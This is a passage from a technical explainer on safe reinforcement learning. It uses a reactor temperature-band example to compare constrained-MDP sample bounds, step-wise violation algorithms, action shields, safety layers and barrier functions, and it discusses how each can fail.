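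A designer who cares only about the final policy can learn it with fewer episodes. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) proves that SAh³/ε² episodes are enough, up to logarithmic factors, to find a policy whose reward shortfall and overrun are both at most ε. No algorithm can improve on this rate, even when there is no constraint. If the final policy must have no overrun, the number rises to SAh⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the furthest any policy can stay below the budget. This rate also matches a known lower bound. For the reactor, h is 100 and ζ is about 8, so ruling out overrun takes roughly 155 times as many episodes.

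These guarantees apply to the tabular setting, and the paper's main text presents no experiments. The guarantees also do not protect the plant during training. The final policy picks one of the training policies at random for each episode, and only the average of those policies has to meet the budget, so some of them may exceed it.

### Adding up every bad step

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, do not allow good steps to offset bad ones even within an episode. If c(s) is the cost of a state and τ the limit for each step, they add up max(0, c(s) − τ) over every step of training. With a cost of 1 out of band and 0 in band, and τ = 0, this total is the number of out-of-band steps that actually occur. Their algorithm, SUCBVI, works like this:

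1. Treat every state as safe until repeated cost measurements show that it is not.
2. Work backwards through the episode. Mark a state as potentially unsafe if every action there has been followed at least once by an unsafe or potentially unsafe state.
3. In the other states, consider only actions that have never led to a marked state. Choose the one with the highest optimistic estimate of future reward.
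4. Run the episode and record any new transitions.

Unlike OptPess-LP, SUCBVI is optimistic about safety, so the agent learns what is unsafe by experiencing it. Xiong and colleagues bound the total excess during T steps of training by about √(ST) + S²Ah².

The first term comes from noisy measurements. If a state's cost is above the limit by a small amount Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² visits to detect the excess. With T/S visits to each state, it can miss an excess of up to about √(S/T), and T steps with that excess add up to √(ST). The second term comes from discovering new transitions, which can happen at most S²Ah times and can spoil up to h steps each time.

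They also prove that any algorithm that keeps its regret below a fixed fraction of the maximum on every problem must have a total excess at least on the order of √(ST) on some problem. The hard cases are states whose cost is barely above the limit.

A count of out-of-band steps avoids these cases, because every out-of-band state is a full unit above the limit. The first term then shrinks to about S, and the bound no longer grows with T, though it can still be large. With 10 states, 2 actions and 100-step episodes, S²Ah² is 2 million, so the bound is of little use until training has lasted much longer than 20,000 episodes.

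SUCBVI's guarantee is for tabular problems. In simulations by Xiong and colleagues, SUCBVI's reward approached that of the best policy that never enters an unsafe state. Algorithms with a cap on the average settled on policies that still occasionally entered unsafe states.

The guarantee requires a policy that is certain to avoid unsafe states. The reactor has no such policy, because it can leave the band even on the slow setting. SUCBVI would eventually mark the in-band state as potentially unsafe. It would then ignore safety there and choose the fast setting, because that has the higher reward.

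## How does a shield block unsafe actions, and when does it fail?

A shield checks each action the agent chooses before it takes effect, and blocks or replaces those it classifies as unsafe. A penalty only discourages an unsafe action, but a shield can rule it out from the first step of training. The shield needs a model of which states each action can lead to, which the designer has to supply or the agent has to learn.

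### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the calculation with a hot water tank. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and an open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The designer computes the shield as follows:

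1. Write a model that lists, for each state and action, every state that could come next. The model needs no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the heater's energy use.
2. Mark the forbidden states, here an empty tank and a full one.
3. Mark every other state in which each available action could lead to a marked state. Repeat this until it adds no new states.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions whose possible next states are all unmarked.

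The resulting shield never lets the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could raise the level to 99. When the level gets too low, the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres. Both rules take effect well inside the permitted range, because an agent that waited until the tank was almost full could no longer prevent an overflow.

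Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield keeps the process out of the forbidden states and blocks no more actions than the model requires. According to *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the computing time is proportional to the number of states. But ten quantities with ten levels each make ten billion states, so the designer usually has to simplify the model.

*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) points out that no shield can guarantee safety from a marked state. The reactor can leave the band on either setting, so an absolute shield is impossible for it.

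A probabilistic shield instead allows actions with a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines the risk of an action as the probability of eventually reaching a forbidden state if the agent takes that action and then acts as safely as possible. The shield blocks every action whose risk exceeds a threshold. If no action passes, it allows only the least risky ones.

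### Masking actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. With masking, the shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. With replacement, the agent can propose any action, and the shield substitutes a safe one if the proposed action is unsafe.

Masking requires a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. Replacement works with any learning algorithm and even with a finished policy, but Pranger and Könighofer warn that it can bias learning. If the reactor's agent proposes fast and the shield substitutes slow, but the algorithm credits the result to fast, the agent learns that fast rarely leaves the band.

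Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to reward an agent when the shield replaces its unsafe action. The agent can receive a penalty for the action it proposed, which teaches it to avoid that action without carrying it out, or it can receive the reward for the substitute. In either case, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield must stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues also suggest that the agent submit a ranked list of actions, so that the shield can select the highest-ranked safe one.

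A shield added only after training tends to interfere more than one used during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) explains that agents trained with masking learn a nearly optimal strategy for the actions available to them, while agents trained without a shield may learn an unsafe strategy that the shield then keeps overriding.

### Continuous actions

A coolant valve with a continuous range has infinitely many positions, so a shield cannot check them one by one. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that calculates the smallest correction needed. For a quantity x with upper limit C, it predicts the next value as

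next x ≈ x + g(s) · a

where a is the action and g(s) is the output of a small neural network that estimates how strongly the action affects x in state s. If the predicted value exceeds C, the layer replaces a with a − λg(s), where

λ = max(0, (x + g(s) · a − C)/(g(s) · g(s)))

This λ is also a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer calculates it at every step instead of adjusting it during training. If the reactor is at 159 °C and each unit of heating raises the temperature by 2 degrees, a proposal of one unit would take it to 161 °C. With a limit of 160 °C, λ is 1/4, and the layer cuts the heating to half a unit.

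The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. A target band for a single quantity meets this condition, because the quantity cannot be too high and too low at once. In four simulated tasks, where a ball or spaceship had to stay between walls, agents with the safety layer broke no limits in any test episode throughout training. Agents that only received penalties near the walls broke many, however wide the penalised zone was.

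These results depend on favourable conditions. The movements were deterministic, and Dalal and colleagues tightened the limits slightly to leave room for inertia. They also trained the prediction network beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, ending each episode if the agent hit a limit. On a real plant, those violations would count too, unless suitable records already existed to train the network on.

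Control barrier functions, a standard tool in control engineering, limit how fast a quantity may approach the edge of the band. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or positive exactly where the process is safe, such as 160 °C minus the temperature. Each action must then satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − α) · h(present state)

for some α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, the temperature may rise by at most 1 degree from 155 °C, but only by 0.2 degrees from 159 °C. If h starts at or above zero and some action always meets the condition, h never becomes negative. Finding a suitable h can be difficult, and *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems* (2023) notes that building a valid safety filter often requires expert knowledge of the system.

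### Shields and budgets

A shield that limits the risk of each action uses a budget poorly. In the reactor, a shield that blocks actions with an exit chance above 0.1 always forbids the fast setting. This leaves about four fifths of the budget unused, and the plant makes 28% less product than with the best mixture. Raising the limit to 0.2 always allows the fast setting, and running it all the time exceeds the budget. No fixed limit on the exit chance produces the best mixture, for the same reason that no fixed penalty does.

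The shield can do better if it tracks the remaining budget, as some of the methods in earlier sections do. It then blocks an action if the risk of exceeding the budget is above 10%, assuming that the controller uses the slow setting afterwards. With three steps left in the episode and the process in band, the result depends on the budget:

| Out-of-band steps still permitted | Risk on fast | Risk on slow | Settings allowed |
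|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.04% | Both |
| 0 | 23% | 5.9% | Slow only |

If one more out-of-band step is allowed, the process would have to leave the band on the first step, return on the second and leave again on the third to exceed the limit, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.4%. If no more are allowed, any exit exceeds the limit, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.8 × 0.98² ≈ 23%.

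*From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* uses a simpler rule. At each step, the shield allows only actions whose cost is at most the remaining budget divided by the number of steps left. Since each step uses at most an equal share of what remains, the total cannot exceed the budget. The proof assumes that the shield can calculate each action's cost in advance and that some action always meets the limit.

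For a count, this rule is too strict, because each step costs 0 or 1 and the limit is usually far below 1. A designer could instead compare the chance of leaving the band with the limit. The shield would then block the fast setting at the start, when the limit is 10/100 = 0.1, but allow it after 60 steps with one out-of-band step, when the limit is 9/40 = 0.225. However, the guarantee would no longer cover the actual count, which could exceed the budget by chance.

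The method also tightens its limit in dense or changing traffic. In four simulated driving tasks, it reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The paper lists the minimum distance to other vehicles or boundaries for only one traffic setting. In that setting the distance fell in all four tasks, so the method did not simply keep the cars further apart. The paper compares the method only with the same agent without a shield, so the experiment does not show how much the budget rule contributed.

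A budget that applies only on average allows more than these rules do. *ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example with two actions and an average cost limit of 0.5, where the best policy takes each action half of the time. An absolute shield blocks the costly action. Methods that track the remaining budget, such as Sauté RL, also exclude it because taking it can push a single episode over the limit.

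ProSh instead restricts the probabilities of the agent's actions. If the expected cost of the agent's choice is too high, the shield mixes in the safest action just often enough to bring the expected cost within the limit. With the reactor's budget spread evenly over time, an agent that always proposed fast would be allowed to take that action in about 51% of in-band steps, which is the best mixture. ProSh learns its cost estimates from experience, so its bound on the expected cost during training depends on how accurate those estimates are.

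*Beyond Hard Constraints* also carries a budget forward in expectation. It notes that subtracting the actual costs from the budget and then restricting the agent to actions that fit the remainder does not guarantee safety when transitions are random.

### Why small risks add up

A shield that limits the risk of each action does not limit the total risk, because the agent can take many risky actions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of failure. The last step has an unavoidable 10% chance of failure. A shield with a 20% limit allows each risky action, because the risk from then on is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% if the agent takes the safe action whenever it can afterwards. An agent that takes both risky actions fails with probability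 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

The budget-aware shield for the reactor has the same weakness. With 19 steps left and one out-of-band step permitted, the fast setting has a calculated 9.4% risk of exceeding the budget, so the shield allows it. The calculation assumes that the agent uses the slow setting from the next step on. If the agent keeps choosing fast until the process leaves the band, the risk is about 23%.

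Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can fully solve this problem. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a process for which no shield can do both of the following:

- keep the total risk within the limit for every agent
- leave every agent alone that would have stayed within the limit anyway

Their example starts with a random event that sends the process to one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a dangerous one that always causes failure, and the limit on the total risk is 50%. An agent that plans to take the dangerous action in only one state stays within the limit, while an agent that plans to take it in both always fails. When an agent proposes the dangerous action, the shield cannot determine which kind of agent proposed it, because that depends on what the agent would have done in the other state.

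This result also applies to counting constraints. If the designer adds the count to the state and forbids every state whose count is above the budget, the chance of exceeding the budget equals the chance of reaching a forbidden state.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for a compromise. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible in situations that did not arise. It never blocks a safe policy, but the total risk can exceed the limit. Their pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and keeps the total risk within the limit, but in tests it was about as restrictive as an absolute shield.

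The shields that worked best start by allowing only the safest actions and add risky choices one at a time. The designer adds a choice only if the worst policy that the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The choices can come from recorded data or from the agent's own earlier episodes. If they come from the agent's own episodes, the shield may change only between episodes, because changes during an episode would break the guarantee.

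Heck and colleagues tested the shields with several agents, including one that maximised reward and ignored safety. For that agent, the results in two of the tasks were:

| Shield | Drone delivery, limit 20%: risk | Actions allowed | Power management, limit 5%: risk | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | 0% | 21% | 0% | 77% |
| Limit on each action | 24% | 100% | 48% | 100% |
| Built from recorded choices | 20% | 66% | 5% | 85% |
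| Built during operation | 16% | 54% | 4.7% | 84% |

The shield with a limit on each action had no effect here, since the risks were the same as without a shield. The two new shields kept the risk within the limit and allowed more actions than the absolute shield. This advantage was small when the limit was strict. With a 5% limit in the drone task, the shield built from recorded choices allowed 26% of actions, compared with 21% for the absolute shield. All of these shields require the exact transition probabilities.

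### Shields with an exact model and with a learned one

Shields can work very well during training if the model is exact. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents in two small grid worlds, for which their software generates the shield's model automatically. In one, the agent had to cross slippery ground beside lava. With risk limits of 1% and 0.1% per action, it earned high rewards early and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell in throughout training. In the other, the agent had to avoid a patrolling opponent. With a risk limit of zero, it soon learned to reach the goal, while the agent without a shield kept getting caught. They averaged each result over five runs.

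Few plants have an exact model, and probabilities estimated from a few trials of each action can be badly wrong. If the reactor's fast setting is tried ten times, there is an 11% chance that the process never leaves the band. In that case, a shield based on the observed frequency would assign the fast setting zero risk.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates a range for each transition probability and builds the shield for the worst values in that range. After ten trials without an exit, the 95% range for the chance of an exit extends up to 31%, so a shield with a limit of 10% would still block the fast setting. It would also block the slow setting if that had only ten trials too. The shield also gives each possible next state its own risk allowance, and the average of these must never exceed the current state's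 allowance. This keeps the total risk within the limit as long as the learned ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with high confidence.

The tests covered two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and a Pac-Man game, with between 10 and 20,000 trials of each action in each state. Shields based on observed frequencies often missed the required level of safety with small and medium samples. The robust shields met it, though with less reward until there was more data. With the smallest samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The safety figures are fairly rough, since they come from only 15 test episodes at a time and three training runs.

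The trials took place in a simulator. On a real plant, the agent would have to take risky actions to collect the data. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) address this in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by learning the model, the shield and the policy together. The designer specifies which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The agent records what happens, and every 1,000 episodes the software re-estimates the probabilities and computes a new shield.

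A cautious shield could block rarely tried actions forever, so in 5% of steps the agent picks at random from all actions, including blocked ones. When Brorholt and colleagues limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent missed better routes in two of five tasks. Training with this method is therefore safer than training without a shield, but the agent can still take unsafe actions.

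Each experiment was repeated 100 times. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a dangerous gravity well, 99.2% of the final episodes were unsafe without a shield and about 4% were unsafe with the adaptive shield. The adaptive shield also reduced the reward from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield that used the true probabilities had a similar failure rate, 4.5%, but allowed a reward of 19.9, so the agent lost much of its reward because the probabilities were unknown.

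A cautious shield did not always improve safety. In an aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route, and its data made that route seem safer than unexplored ones. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one may have existed.

### Other causes of failure

The shield described by Alshiekh and colleagues guarantees safety only until the process does something its model excludes. The water tank's shield, for example, assumes that at most 2 litres flow in per second. If a pressure surge raises this to 2.5, opening the valve at 93 litres can add 7.5 litres and make the tank overflow. The designer can widen the model to include larger disturbances, but the shield then blocks more actions.

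A shield designed with a simplified model may still work well enough. The filter in *ShieldNN* (2020) was designed with a simple vehicle model, and it kept three trained driving agents safe from obstacles in a simulator with more complicated dynamics. But a shield protects only against the dangers its designer has specified, and it can make others more likely. Agents trained with the ShieldNN filter hit the curb more often than those trained without it.

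**Delayed effects.** A shield must look far enough ahead to catch an action whose consequences come later. Brorholt and colleagues built a task in which the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a risk of failure, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield let the agent take the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, compared with none when the lookahead was 100 steps or more. In the gravity task, extending the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

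Late measurements cause a similar problem. If the water level reading is two seconds old and the valve is open, the tank may hold 4 litres more than the reading shows. The shield must therefore close the valve at a reading 4 litres lower than it would without the delay. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* deals with shields that account for such delays.

Some states have no safe action. For example, if the reactor has no budget left and at least six steps to go, even the slow setting has a risk above 10%. The shield can then only choose the least risky setting, and its limit no longer holds. An absolute shield avoids such states if the process starts in an unmarked state and the model is correct. A probabilistic shield can reach them through bad luck, so the designer should find out how often this happens and what the fallback does. An emergency shutdown may be better than continuing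 on the slow setting.

An agent trained with a shield may come to depend on it, because an agent that never experiences the consequences of unsafe actions may not learn to avoid them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested agents for the game Snake with the shield switched off. Agents trained without a shield did better than those trained with one, even when the shielded agents had received a penalty of 100 for every blocked action. The paper suggests that the penalty made it harder to learn the actual danger because it applied to actions that might lead to an accident later.

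Keeping the shield on permanently avoids the problem. If the operator wants to remove it, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) recommends applying it with a probability that falls over time. The agent then takes some unsafe actions and learns from them, so this is only suitable where such actions do limited harm.

### Combining shields with Lagrangian training

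Lagrangian training needs no model, but it usually exceeds the budget at first. A shield can protect the plant from the start if its model is good enough. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control* therefore describes the two as complementary. Constrained training makes the agent propose fewer unsafe actions, and the shield blocks the rest.

The reactor's designer could use a Lagrangian method for mild excursions and a shield for severe ones. The Lagrangian method would limit the number of steps outside the band of 150 to 160 °C, and the shield would keep the temperature below 175 °C if the vessel could be damaged above that. Mild excursions are frequent enough for the agent to learn from. The shield only has to prevent severe ones, and a rough worst-case model may be enough for that.

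Another way is to switch from a penalty to a shield when the budget runs out. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) describes agents that defend a computer network under several cost budgets. While a budget lasts, costly actions incur a Lagrangian penalty. Once it is spent, the shield blocks every action with an immediate cost to that budget. This suits costs that follow directly from the action, but in the reactor, blocking every risky action would leave the controller with no action to take.

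The two methods can also interfere with each other. If a shield replaces every fast step in the reactor with a slow one, the count is 1.96 per 100, under the budget of 10. The multiplier λ therefore falls to zero, and nothing discourages the agent from proposing fast at every step. The count stays low while the shield works, but if the shield fails, the process is out of band for 16.7 steps per 100. The network-defence agents avoid part of this problem because their training tracks and penalises shield overrides.
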